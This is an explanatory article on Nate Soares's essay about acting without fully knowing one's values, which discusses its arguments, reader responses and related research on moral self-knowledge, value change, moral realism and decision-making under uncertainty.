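# "You don't get to know what you're fighting for": Nate Soares's essay on acting without full knowledge of one's values

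## What does the essay argue, and what was it written to do?

"You don't get to know what you're fighting for" is a short essay on motivation and ethics that Nate Soares published on his blog, Minding Our Way, in May 2015. Soares argues that nobody can yet say exactly what they value, meaning what they care about for its own sake, but that people can still see what to do next. At the time, he worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and he later became its president.

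The essay belongs to *Replacing Guilt*, a series of about forty posts that Soares wrote over nearly a year to help people stop driving themselves with guilt and find motives of their own. The series has two preliminary posts followed by five arcs, and this essay ends the first arc, "Fighting for something". The essay's publication date, May 2015, comes from the web address of its closing comic, Matt Rhodes's "My Hero", which the blog files under that month. Truda and Soares (2021), in *Replacing Guilt*, give the address in the notes to their audio edition.

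### Listless guilt and the essays before this one

Soares posts on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and decision-making, under the name So8res. *Replacing guilt* (So8res, 2015) opened the arc there on 19 April 2015. In it, he set out to deal first with what he calls listless guilt, the vague feeling that one should be doing something more, without any idea what. It might come after a whole day of video games. In his experience, willpower does not remove it in most people. He recommends examining the feeling until one either finds something worth working towards or finds that nothing is missing. He had mostly met this guilt in people with nihilistic beliefs, for example that nobody can matter or that altruism does not exist, and the next three essays are largely an answer to those beliefs.

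"The Stamp Collector" is a parable about a robot that always picks the option that will get it the most stamps. Some philosophers notice that the robot knows the world only through its sensors and conclude that it must really be trying to get a high number on its internal counter. Soares replies that the robot chooses based on how many stamps it predicts it will actually have, and that people can care about the world outside their heads in the same way.

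In "You're allowed to fight for something", a psychologist offers a hermit one dollar for permission to shoot the hermit's dog. The psychologist would then erase the hermit's memory of the deal and fake every later perception of the dog. Most people refuse, which Soares takes as a sign that they care about more than their own experiences. He urges readers to find one thing in the world they want changed.

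"Caring about something larger than yourself" explains why Soares cares about strangers even though he feels more for his friends. On reflection, he sides with a quiet sense of fairness over feelings that he thinks evolution shaped for life in a tribe.

The earlier essays in the arc encourage readers with listless guilt to pick a cause. Soares expects this to turn their vague guilt into a sharper guilt about not doing one specific thing, which hurts more but which he knows how to treat. Readers could conclude, however, that Soares has a complete account of his own goal, or that they need one of theirs before they can begin. "You don't get to know what you're fighting for", the last essay in the arc, is meant to prevent both conclusions. It ends by advising listless readers to remember that they have something to fight for, to distrust any exact statement of it, and to expect it to shift as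 they learn more.

### The argument

Soares begins by noting that readers of his recent posts might think he is fighting to raise the odds of human survival, end unwanted death or reduce suffering. He does work on such things, but he calls them negative motivations because each aims to prevent or end something bad. He has strong feelings about what he is fighting for but can't describe it well, and he doubts that anyone else can do much better.

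The difference lies in how much a goal specifies, not in its wording, since anyone who is against death could as easily say they are for life. A cure for Alzheimer's disease would remove one harm from the future but leave open what people should do with the memories they keep. A positive account, in Soares's sense, would have to specify that too.

One source of Soares's doubt is a reader's comment. In an earlier post on rationality, he had claimed that reasoning well affects how far people can get toward their goals but has little to do with what those goals are. The commenter called such claims white lies, because working out how to reach a goal often changes the goal. Someone who asks how best to serve God may stop believing in God. Someone who asks how to make a relationship happy may discover that their partner is a narcissist, or that both of them should find other people. Someone who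 wants to lift their neighbourhood out of poverty may end up trying to earn as much money as possible to donate. Soares accepts the point and adds that seeming simple, objective or sophisticated does not protect a goal from such change.

These cases show different things. The person with the poor neighbourhood has changed plans, but may want the same thing as before. The person in the bad relationship presumably wanted happiness and thought this relationship would bring it. Losing one's faith takes away what the goal was about, but Soares expects that his imagined ex-believer would still want humanity to flourish. The commenter's cases are therefore good evidence that people misdescribe what they want, but weaker evidence that their underlying values change. They don't settle whether reflection uncovers a person's values or partly creates them.

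Soares then turns to people who think they avoid the problem because they have a theory. His example is total hedonic utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of pleasure minus suffering. Although this sounds exact, Soares asks what counts as a mind or a preference, who gets to interpret people's preferences, and by what process. He also asks whether there is an obligation to create people who do not exist, and whether a mind matters more if two copies of it run side by side. He doubts that these questions have objective answers. If they don't, utilitarians must answer them by consulting their own values, which the theory was supposed to state.

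Some of his questions are harder for the view to answer than others. A total utilitarian can answer the one about creating people, because an extra happy life adds to the sum and so, other things being equal, makes the outcome better. Questions about preferences belong to a different theory, preference utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by how far people get what they want. A hedonist counts only how experiences feel, but faces a parallel difficulty in saying which states count as pleasure and how to compare pleasure between minds. The question about copies is the hardest to avoid, because adding up pleasure requires counting who feels it, and the definition contains no rule for counting two identical minds in identical states.

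Even if a utilitarian settled all this, Soares doubts that the result would match what most people care about. He imagines an old friend who eats a sandwich that unexpectedly alters their preferences, so that they now want only to stare at a white wall all day without interruption. He asks whether the reader would feel morally obliged to find the friend a wall and keep other people away. If a button could return the friend to the way they were just before the sandwich, Soares would press it. He feels loyalty to the person he has known and to their history, as well as to the mind now facing the wall.

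A simple count of satisfied preferences favors leaving the friend where they are, because their one wish is very easy to grant and the button would frustrate it. Anyone who would press the button out of loyalty therefore cares about something the count leaves out. The thought experiment reveals this value in people who share Soares's reaction, but it does not refute utilitarianism as a theory of what is best, and Soares does not claim that it does.

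A committed utilitarian has several answers. A hedonist would want to know how staring at the wall feels, which the story never mentions. If it feels like very little, the friend's old life probably held more pleasure, so the hedonist would press the button too, partly to end the grief of everyone who misses the friend. If it feels like bliss, the hedonist may well leave the friend alone and treat the urge to press the button as an understandable bias. A preference utilitarian could press it without appealing to loyalty, because before the sandwich the friend surely wished never to become someone like this.

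The charge of bias is especially awkward for Soares because, in his previous essay, he overruled his stronger feelings for people close to him as leftovers from tribal life. A utilitarian can describe loyalty to an old friend the same way. Soares could answer that this loyalty survives his reflection, while his irritation with strangers does not. But that answer depends on what he endorses after reflection, and someone else may reflect just as carefully and endorse total pleasure as the goal.

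Soares recognises that his answer raises further problems. If he owes something to his friend's former self, he wonders whether he must also "save" people who naturally want to wirehead, or stimulate their brains directly for pleasure. He also wonders whether he has obligations to the values his friend held as a teenager, and whether he should maximise the utility of babies before they grow up. He grants that some people have picked simple definitions and accepted whatever follows, even caring a little about the preferences of rocks. He responds that a person can accept every consequence of a theory and still be wrong that it describes what they care about. He says the same of theists and of deontologists, who judge acts by duties and rules.

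That response needs an account of how people could be wrong about their own values, especially since Soares holds that there is no objective morality and that things matter only to someone. On his view, what matters to a person is a fact about that person, and people can be mistaken about such facts, so a person's morality is not simply whatever they declare it to be. His example is someone who claims to believe that killing people is fine, but is lying. The example is weaker than his point because a liar knows the truth. It shows that people can misstate their values, but Soares needs to show that they can sincerely hold false beliefs about them. For that he relies on a brief remark that the mind is only part of the brain, which implies that people cannot inspect some of what moves them.

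Soares expects those hidden facts to be complicated because of how human values evolved. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate what kept them alive, and it left their descendants with a liking for salt and fat. He tells this as a joke in which Time tries to build one kind of mind and gets another, and he warns against taking the personification seriously. The same process produced his sense of beauty, his wonder, his capacity to love, and the faculty with which he approves of some impulses and disapproves of others. He calls people "a thousand shards of desire", an image that goes back to Yudkowsky's essay "Thou Art Godshatter", and concludes that a short, simple description of human values would be very surprising.

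It is reasonable to infer that values with a tangled history would probably take a long description, though such a history can produce a simple result. But complexity alone does not stop people from knowing their values, since people can master long and irregular things, as tax lawyers do. Soares fills this gap by also claiming that humans do not yet have the introspective ability or philosophical sophistication to know their values.

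Soares thinks people can act without fully knowing their values because they already have plenty of evidence about them. He mostly prefers pleasure to pain and joy to sadness, for example, so he knows the general direction even though he can't name the exact goal. This is also why he talks so much about disease and extinction. He is surer that he opposes these than he is of any ideal, because whatever he turns out to want, he is fairly confident that he wants humans or post-humans to be around to see it. He adds that the world is in bad enough shape that people do not need to know exactly what they are fighting for, which is most of his case for acting before anyone has worked out the goal.

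### What Soares argues and what he asserts

Soares argues for the fairly modest claim that a one-line statement of someone's values is probably wrong or incomplete. The commenter's cases, the gaps in utilitarianism, the friend at the wall and the history of the species each support this claim separately, so a reader who rejects one can keep the others.

Soares makes other claims in the essay without arguing for them. One is his denial of moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone wants or believes. He expresses it through the image of a tablet that does not exist between the galaxies. Although this denial is prominent, a moral realist could accept most of the essay after changing a few sentences, because a realist can be as ignorant of the objective good as Soares is of his own desires.

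Soares also writes of a "massive and well-documented incentive" for people to believe that their own values are simple, but he cites no documentation. Nor does he support his forecast that humanity will probably map out its values if it survives long enough. He is more careful about everyone's ignorance, saying only that he finds it very unlikely that anybody can pin down exactly what they care about. He is less careful about people who claim they can, saying they have either talked themselves into a falsehood or are selling something. That lets him dismiss a counterexample without examining it, and a utilitarian who had thought hard about copies and sandwiches could fairly object.

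### How readers have used it

The essay has drawn little discussion of its own. So8res (2022) collected the series in *Replacing Guilt* on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical research on AI safety, and the listing there shows no comments. Readers who write about the essay mostly do so while going through the whole series.

The warmest response comes from a LessWrong review of the opening part, which names this essay as one of its three standout chapters. The reviewer read it mainly as giving permission to choose a direction as best one can and work towards it, which some people need because they overthink and believe they must know exactly what they are fighting for. The reviewer also admired Soares's habit of ending his reasons with facts that just happen to be true of him, and quoted his lines on mattering as an example. The review barely mentions the warning against false certainty,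 which takes up far more of the essay than the permission does.

In *A summary of every Replacing Guilt post*, Akash summarises the essay in two sentences, saying that it is very hard to know what we care about, and that sometimes the world is bad enough that we do not need to know, because there are obvious atrocities to prevent. This keeps both halves of the argument but states the practical half more cautiously. Soares writes as though the state of the world generally excuses people from knowing their exact goal, whereas Akash says it only sometimes does. Akash preferred other parts of the series. The ten favourites quoted in *An unofficial Replacing Guilt tier list* include "The Stamp Collector" but nothing from this essay.

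Another LessWrong reader, who summarised the series after listening to the audiobook, attributes to Soares a kind of existentialism in which only the goals people affirm for themselves have value. Much of the series can be read that way, because Soares advises dropping every goal that comes from outside. This essay does not fit that reading well, because he insists that people can sincerely affirm a goal and be wrong about caring for it. Later in the summary, its writer does allow that people may fail to identify their deepest values and that such self-knowledge is hard to gain.

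## Are a person's values there to be discovered, or partly made?

In "You don't get to know what you're fighting for", Soares writes as if each person's values already exist and have yet to be discovered. He says there are facts about what people care about, and that humanity will probably map them if it survives long enough. In the previous essay, "Caring about something larger than yourself", he asks why he cares about all people and answers, "In large part, by choice." People don't normally choose facts that they have yet to discover, so the two essays seem to conflict.

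### How Soares chooses

Soares decides between his stronger feelings for friends and his sense of fairness by asking where each comes from. The feelings look to him like leftovers from tribal life, while the sense of fairness seems to go "straight to the core of what I value". So he tries to act on fairness, even though the feelings persist. He wants to resolve the conflict because he also cares about removing inconsistencies in himself.

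This can fit the discovery view. Soares says he knows which side he is more loyal to. If that loyalty existed before he reflected, his choice revealed it, much as someone who has to give up one of two jobs may learn from the decision which one they liked more. He also describes a friend who claimed to care only about people close to him but worried a great deal about everyone's privacy online. When Soares asked why, the friend eventually said he cared about people's freedom in general. The friend then noticed the inconsistency and insisted he only wanted the pleasant feeling he got from caring about it. Soares thinks people like this friend are usually confused about a concern they already have.

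However, the step about origins is weaker than it looks, because evolution produced the sense of fairness as well as the tribal feelings. In the later essay, Soares admits that his faculty of approval came from the same process. An evolutionary origin therefore can't show that one reaction is arbitrary and the other deep. The difference is that he approves of fairness and not of the tribal feelings, and he concedes that somebody else might settle the conflict the opposite way and give up fairness.

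Much then depends on whether his approval was settled in advance. If he would have sided with fairness whatever his mood and whichever reaction he examined first, there was a fact for him to discover. If he could easily have sided with his friends, the choice helped make him someone who cares about strangers. The essays don't settle this, and they are also compatible with a mixed view, in which a person's nature rules out many values and choice settles some of the rest. Once the person has chosen, there is a fact about what they care about. But nobody could yet draw the whole map of values that Soares hopes for, because people have not made all the choices it would record.

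### Moral opinions that people fail to recognise

Soares's argument also requires that people can be sincerely wrong about their values, and his example of a liar does not show this. Some of the most direct evidence for such mistakes comes from an experiment that used a magic trick. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people walking through a park in Sweden to rate twelve moral statements from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement). About half the participants rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The others rated current controversies, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

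The questionnaire was on a clipboard, and some of the statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded that page behind the board, the slip stuck to the back of the board and exposed a new set of statements, some with the opposite meaning, beside the unchanged ratings. The experimenters then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which now expressed the opposite of what the participants had said a few minutes earlier.

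Participants caught 44% of the reversals among the principles and 50% among the controversies. These figures include cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. In all, 69% of participants accepted at least one of their two reversed answers, and 53% argued for the opposite of their original view so clearly that three raters who did not know the original answers all agreed on which side they were taking.

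Indifference doesn't explain all of this. The missed reversals moved people's answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, and participants missed almost a third of the reversals even when they had chosen 1 or 9. People who rated a statement more extremely noticed its reversal more often, but those who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing.

A participant who defends a reversed answer may have had a settled view all along and misread it. *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*, a philosophy paper on such experiments, calls this "choice error" and distinguishes it from "choice change", in which people are right about their current view but do not realise that it has changed. The paper favours choice change for many cases. The participant may also never have had a settled view, and may have worked out an answer each time someone asked. Of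 these three explanations, choice error supports Soares most directly. Hall and colleagues leave open whether the attitudes existed before the experiment or participants formed them on the spot.

Opinions about surveillance also differ from values in Soares's sense. Someone who values both privacy and safety for their own sake can sincerely argue for either policy without having changed or misjudged either value. The general principles are closer to such values, because several of them are about what matters more. People missed reversals of those principles about as often.

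Later experiments give mixed evidence. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, a 2017 study from Argentina, people were less confident about reversed answers even when they had not noticed the reversal. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* also reports covert detection, based partly on pupil size. Some trace of the original choice therefore seems to survive, though it could be a memory of the answer rather than a lasting value.

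On the other side, *Depolarizing American voters* found that giving voters false feedback about their survey answers made them, at least briefly, see themselves as more open to rival candidates. The researchers think participants inferred their reasons from the answers they had supposedly given. Johansson, Hall and Gärdenfors go further, suggesting that people who talk themselves into a preference to convince others may end up really having it.

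### Preferences that people build when asked

That suggestion is part of a broader view that rivals the discovery view. In "The Construction of Preference" (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often build their preferences while answering questions about them, instead of looking up an answer they already hold. Much of the evidence came from experiments with bets. Many people choose a good chance of a small prize over a small chance of a large one, but then ask a higher price to sell the second bet. Choosing and pricing are both ways to show which bet they value more, yet the results conflict. If these people have a fixed ranking, at least one of these methods doesn't reveal it. Slovic asked in what sense such preferences exist.

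His view would support one of Soares's claims and weaken another. If people have not yet formed some of their values, a one-line summary of those values is even less likely to be complete. But Soares also says that a person's morality is not simply whatever they declare it to be, and on some questions a careful declaration may settle the matter. Soares's questions for utilitarians are probably among them. Few people have had to decide how much a second, identical copy of a mind matters, so there may be no fact yet about what they think. A general preference for pleasure over pain is much less likely to depend on a declaration, because people show it in so many situations. Someone could therefore have stable broad concerns and still have to construct the trade-offs between them.

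Researchers could tell some of these cases apart by asking the same person in several ways, weeks apart. Steady answers would suggest that the value was already there, not constructed in response to the question. People's answers about the bets changed with how the question was asked, which suggests construction. The Swedish study can't settle the question for moral opinions, because the experimenters explained the trick straight afterwards and so couldn't see whether the new opinions would have lasted.

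### How well people foresee changes in their values

Soares expects people's goals to shift as they learn more about the world, and psychologists have evidence that people underestimate such shifts. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked 2,717 adults, recruited through the website of a French television show about happiness, to rate the importance of ten basic values, such as security, success and hedonism. Some participants then rated the values as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to in ten years' time. The researchers compared people's forecasts with the memories of those ten years older, for example the forecasts of 18-year-olds with the memories of 28-year-olds. People expected less change than the older group remembered. The gap narrowed with age but remained among participants over 50.

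Ten days after Quoidbach and colleagues published their study, Jarrett (2013) objected in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that they had relied on memories instead of data on actual change. They had partly addressed this for personality, using data from 3,808 Americans who took a personality test twice, about nine years apart. The Americans' actual change was close to what the French show's viewers remembered and clearly larger than what the viewers predicted. But the researchers made no such check for values.

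*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) tracked values directly. It followed 155 American college students for a year and another 203, who were about to graduate, for four months. Across measures of values, personality and general knowledge, participants generally changed more than they had predicted, mainly because they failed to foresee declines. For values, a decline meant that something had become less important to them. Some of this change may be noise, because people rarely give identical ratings when they fill in a questionnaire twice, and the researchers counted every difference as change. Participants made their predictions in the same sitting as their first ratings, so the predictions probably contained less of that random variation.

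How common the illusion looks can also depend on how it is measured. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, used a long-running survey of American adults and found that life satisfaction changed more, on average, than people had predicted. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, replied that only 36% of people in the same survey had expected too little change, while 38% were accurate and 26% expected too much. Both results can be true, because an average does not show how many people made the error.

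Culture may also affect the gap between remembered and expected change. Guo and Spina (2019), in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, asked students about ten core values. They found the gap among 82 British students, but 135 Chinese students in Macau expected about as much change as they remembered.

These studies moderately support Soares's advice to expect change, but they are weaker evidence about how well people know their current values. Someone can know exactly what they value today and still fail to foresee what they will value in ten years. When their ratings change, they may have acquired a new value or come to understand an old one better.

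People are poor judges of whether they have discovered a value or formed a new one. Molouki and colleagues cite experiments in which participants treated other people's improvements, but not their declines, as part of those people's true selves. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, suggest that people who improve themselves may feel that they are "uncovering" who they could always have been. Soares approves of his sense of fairness and disapproves of his tribal feelings, so fairness might feel like the core of who he is even if he had only recently come to care about it.

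### If some moral claims are objectively true

Whether people discover their values or partly make them, those values are facts about the person. A moral realist will say that this leaves out whether the person is right to care about those things. Soares denies, without argument, that this question has an objective answer, which puts him at odds with most academic philosophers. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% anti-realism. In their 2009 survey, the figures were 56% and 28%. A majority can be wrong, but these results make it harder to treat the question as closed.

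Soares's account of evolution could be used to argue against objective moral facts, though he doesn't enter that debate himself. The philosopher Sharon Street has argued that natural selection shaped people's basic moral attitudes for reasons unrelated to whether they were true, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if those attitudes matched objective moral facts. Moral realists, who believe such facts exist, can reply that careful reasoning corrects evolved attitudes in ethics, as it has corrected people's intuitions about physics.

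If moral realism is true, people can still misdescribe what they care about, but their complicated desires are no reason to expect the right goal to be complicated. Total hedonic utilitarianism could be the correct moral theory even if nobody wanted what it recommends.

Realism poses a bigger problem for the passage about choice. Soares says that if someone really does care only about their friends, it is not his place to change their preferences. A realist can answer that this person is making a moral mistake, however well they know themselves, and can say the same of someone who still wants other people to suffer after full reflection. Soares could condemn the second person by his own values and try to stop them, but he could not say that they had missed an objective fact about what matters.

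Even some anti-realists think talk of finding one's values leaves out morality. Ajeya Cotra is an AI researcher and part of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. In *The missing mood about EA guilt*, she describes herself as an anti-realist but complains that advice against guilt loses sight of morality. She writes about a general attitude among rationalists in the San Francisco Bay Area and does not mention Soares or his series.

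Cotra says she does her work out of a sense of moral obligation and would not want to become someone who feels no guilt when she falls short. In her view, some people are doing the wrong thing and need to stop, rather than explore their "true values". She compares the advice against guilt to telling a Catholic priest who feels guilty about his lust that he would get more of what he values if he dropped the word "should". An honest friend would either help him keep his vows or tell him that Catholicism is false. Likewise, she thinks people who advise effective altruists against guilt should argue openly that failing to do as much good as possible is not a real moral failure. She grants that dwelling on one's flaws can be a kind of narcissism, and that the demanding morality of many effective altruists may be mistaken.

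Soares partly meets this demand by telling readers outright that there is no objective morality. But in his treatment for listless guilt, he still excuses readers who search honestly and find that nothing is missing. Cotra objects that some of these readers may have had good reason to feel guilty.

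## How can anyone act on values they cannot state?

People who misjudge their values, or are still forming them, can often tell that one outcome is better than another. Soares relies on this when he says he can't tell exactly where he is going but can see which direction the arrow points.

Soares never sets out his practical argument in steps, but it goes roughly as follows. People have enough evidence about their values to rule out most conceivable goals, which leaves a limited range of plausible ones. Reducing harms such as disease would be good under nearly all of these goals, so people can act to reduce such harms now and work out their exact goal later.

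### Three candidate values and three actions

Suppose someone thinks they ultimately value either pleasure minus suffering, people getting what they want, or close relationships and contact with the real world. They could help cure Alzheimer's disease, prevent a pandemic that might end humanity, or give everyone permanent bliss by wireheading. The scores below are illustrative, and zero means leaving things as they are.

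| What the person may value | Cure Alzheimer's | Prevent the pandemic | Permanent bliss for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure minus suffering | +6 | +8 | +10 |
| People getting what they want | +7 | +9 | −5 |
| Close relationships and contact with the real world | +8 | +7 | −9 |

The cure and the prevention of the pandemic have positive scores in every row, so their expected value is positive however the person divides their confidence among the three values. But whether to provide permanent bliss depends on the question the person can't answer. If they find all three values equally likely, its expected score is (10 − 5 − 9) / 3, or about −1.3. If they give pleasure a probability of 50% and each of the others 25%, it rises to +1.5.

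This helps explain why Soares trusts his negative motivations. Disease is bad under all three values, but they imply different answers about how people should spend the future. Making everyone permanently blissful would settle that question for all of them.

The argument identifies good actions, but not always the best one. Preventing the pandemic scores higher than the cure in two rows and lower in the third, so someone who can do only one of them still has to think about their values. A convinced hedonist would choose the bliss over both. Still, the safer actions limit how bad a mistake can be. Preventing the pandemic is never more than 2 points worse than the best action in the same row, while providing the bliss can be 17 points worse. That comparison assumes that a point is worth the same in every row, which is hard to justify, but the plus and minus signs don't depend on that assumption.

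The result also depends on which values are in the table. Someone who thought that illness ennobles people could add a row in which the cure scores badly. Soares needs evidence to leave such rows out. For most people that evidence is strong, because they have often shown that they would rather be well than ill. The Swedish experiment with reversed answers doesn't undermine this evidence, because its questions were about trade-offs such as privacy against security, not whether dementia is bad.

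Soares says he does not need an exact goal to act, but adds, "Not yet, anyway." If people cured the major diseases and made extinction unlikely, more of their remaining choices would resemble the one about permanent bliss. Anyone powerful enough to remove the obvious harms quickly would reach that point soon.

### Keeping the question open

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) gives a different reason for protecting humanity's future. He argues that people who are deeply unsure of their ultimate aims should preserve, and if possible improve, their ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. Preventing existential catastrophes, which he defines as human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, preserves that ability whatever the right aims turn out to be.

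The table shows what such an option could be worth. If the three values are equally likely, providing permanent bliss now has an expected score of about −1.3, and never providing it scores 0. If people could first find out which value is right, and provided the bliss only if it was pleasure, they would have a one-in-three chance of gaining 10 points, an expected score of about +3.3. Waiting is better than providing the bliss now or ruling it out forever, as long as people find out which value is right and act on the answer.

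That condition is demanding, because Bostrom wants humanity to gain far more knowledge and better judgement, a greater ability to coordinate globally, and more technology and resources, all without corrupting its values. He imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they could choose a terrible future that looked best at the time.

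Soares hopes humanity will survive for both reasons. He wants it to survive whatever he turns out to value, and he expects survival to give humanity time to work out what it values. Bostrom's argument relies more on the second reason, because survival is worth much less as a way to keep options open if nobody ever uses those options well.

### Acting for a value one only partly grasps

So far, the advice is to remove harms and wait. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes how people can also pursue something good before they fully understand why it is good. She gives the example of someone who takes a music appreciation class in an interview on Leiter Reports, *Economist Tyler Cowen (George Mason) talks to philosopher Agnes Callard (Chicago)* (2018). The student can't simply give the value of classical music as the reason, because they don't yet see it. They may start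 partly for reasons they already understand, such as pleasing a friend, while knowing that a music lover would have different reasons.

Callard says such a student acts on "proleptic" reasons, which the bookseller Akademika describes as "acknowledged defective versions of the reasons they expect to eventually grasp". In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017), she distinguishes this process, which she calls aspiration and in which people acquire new values through their own work, from self-cultivation, in which they gain skills, habits or beliefs that serve values they already have. According to the review of *Aspiration* in The Philosophers' Magazine, she also rejects the idea that people make one big decision to change and then let the change take its course.

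On Callard's account, Soares can be "for something" without being able to describe it, much as the student can be for classical music. The account also suggests that people learn what matters partly by acting, so someone who postponed every positive project until they knew their values might never learn them. Callard's own career is an example. She told Miller's Book Review in *Philosophy Not Working for You?* that she wrote her dissertation on weakness of will and realised only after other philosophers had refuted it that her topic had been aspiration all along.

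A sceptic could say that the student needs only an ordinary belief that people who love classical music are probably right about it, not a special kind of reason. Either way, the account explains how someone can sensibly pursue an unfamiliar value, but not how they can know it is worth having. A cult recruit may also expect to understand the cult's value later. The music student can at least rely on teachers and friends who already love the music. Humanity has no such guide to its best possible future, because nobody has lived in it.

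### When even the direction of an act is unclear

The table gives scores to outcomes, but people choose actions, and an action can have effects nobody intended. So even if everyone agreed on their values, they could still be unsure which action would turn out best. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), begins with someone who helps an old lady across the road. The delay changes when other people get home, and so which children they conceive. What those children and their descendants do will probably matter far more than the help did. So nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping will turn out better than not helping.

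Greaves thinks this case is harmless. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. The stories cancel out when we calculate the expected value of each choice, so only the benefit to the old lady remains.

She is more worried about cases where people have specific reasons to expect both good and bad long-run effects, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives out insecticide-treated bednets. Evaluators count the young children it saves. But saving children also affects population size, and there are reasonable arguments that this will do good and that it will do harm. These effects could outweigh the lives saved, and the arguments are too different to cancel out.

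*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) puts numbers on a similar case, in which a donor chooses between funding bednets and granting a wish to a critically ill child. Saving a child from malaria is worth 10 points and granting the wish is worth 1. Future generations gain 50 points if natural resources last and lose 100 if they run out. If the donor pays for the wish, the chance of running out is 30%, so the expected score is 1 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 6.

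Suppose that, with the bednets, the evidence allows any chance between 20% and 80%. The expected score then lies anywhere from +30 to −60, and the donor can't say which gift is better. (Kollin and colleagues start their range at 30%, but then the bednets could never help future generations more than the wish does, so the donor would not really be clueless about them.)

They suggest that the donor set aside, or "bracket", the people for whom it is unclear which choice is better. With future generations set aside, the bednets win by 10 points to 1. This matches common sense, but bracketing also allows a person to rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Kollin and colleagues need extra rules to stop such a person from making a series of choices that wastes value.

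Simon Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, defends bednets more directly by asking how the bad effects would come about. Some worry that saving lives leads to overpopulation and collapse, but child mortality and extreme poverty have fallen for decades without the predicted catastrophes. Others worry about local side effects, which people can study. The charity evaluator GiveWell looked into insecticide resistance, damage to local markets for nets, unequal treatment and the loss of skilled workers from other jobs, and concluded that none was likely to outweigh the benefits. The worry that a rescued child might become a brutal military leader is as harmless as the case of the old lady.

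Greaves herself doubts how serious the problem is. Decisions about which job to take, whether to have children or whether to give up caffeine have the same structure, and most people make them without feeling paralysed. Cluelessness is therefore only a limited problem for Soares's argument about everyday harms. It is a serious problem for people who care only about the total of all consequences for everyone, forever, but those who also care in particular about the people they can predictably help still have good reason to cure diseases.

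Efforts to shape humanity's distant future are more exposed to this problem. Friederich points out that cutting nuclear stockpiles could make a first strike more tempting, that research meant to prevent pandemics could cause a lab leak, and that research on artificially cooling the planet could weaken efforts to cut emissions. Unlike a bednet charity, such projects often have no track record to examine. Kollin and colleagues argue that people can know extinction is bad without knowing which actions make it less likely. This matters for Soares, who works on extinction risk and ends his series by urging readers to improve the whole history of the universe.

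Philosophers still disagree about how far this goes. Greaves and MacAskill, in a reply quoted by Kollin and colleagues, defend a focus on the far future and doubt that any plausible range of probabilities is wide enough to defeat their case. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports on a competition that drew 76 essays about cluelessness. In the winning essay, Elliott Thornley argued that even clueless people can rule out options that are not best on any of the probabilities they consider reasonable. The three judges said the essays had not significantly changed their minds, though two of them had co-written *Bracketing Cluelessness*. One of the two, Anthony DiGiovanni, doubts that the best versions of bracketing will give much practical guidance, because bednets seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

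### Is survival a safe goal?

Even if people knew how to prevent extinction, some would not agree that they should. Views that give suffering much more weight than happiness can imply that a future full of people is worse than an empty one. Someone with such a view would add a row to the table in which the cure scores well but preventing the pandemic may score below zero, because it also allows the suffering of later generations. Bostrom grants that existential catastrophes are not bad by definition, since such a catastrophe could prevent something worse. He also notes James Lenman's view that it hardly matters when humanity dies out, as long as it is not too soon.

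One reply is that survivors could change course if they found that their future contained too much suffering, while nobody can undo extinction. That works only if the people in charge would care and could still act, and in the worst futures they probably wouldn't or couldn't. Another reply is that the future will probably contain far more happiness than suffering. In *Better Futures*, William MacAskill (2025) tentatively gives bad things such as suffering 4 to 10 times the weight of good things. At a weight of 10, a future is worth having only if it contains more than ten times as much happiness as suffering. MacAskill expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create bad ones, but he is not at all certain that this settles which problem to work on.

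This disagreement matters little for everyday harms, since people who focus on suffering have especially strong reasons to treat painful diseases. But it weakens Soares's extension of the argument to human survival, because his wish for survival is evidence only about his own values.

MacAskill also worries that humanity may survive but achieve only a little of what it could. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that a surviving humanity can expect a future 10% as good as the best feasible one. Guaranteeing survival would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 80% × 90%, or 72%. The numbers are illustrative, though MacAskill says they are close to his own views, and the comparison leaves out how hard each task is. He considers the difficulty of the tasks the strongest argument against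 his position and concludes only that the two have roughly similar priority.

A future that achieves only a small share of the best possible value could still contain a lot of value. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* gives the example of today's world without its harms, which might reach only a tiny fraction of what is possible. MacAskill's argument therefore gives no reason to doubt that preventing extinction is good, but it does challenge the assumption that people can safely leave the rest until later.

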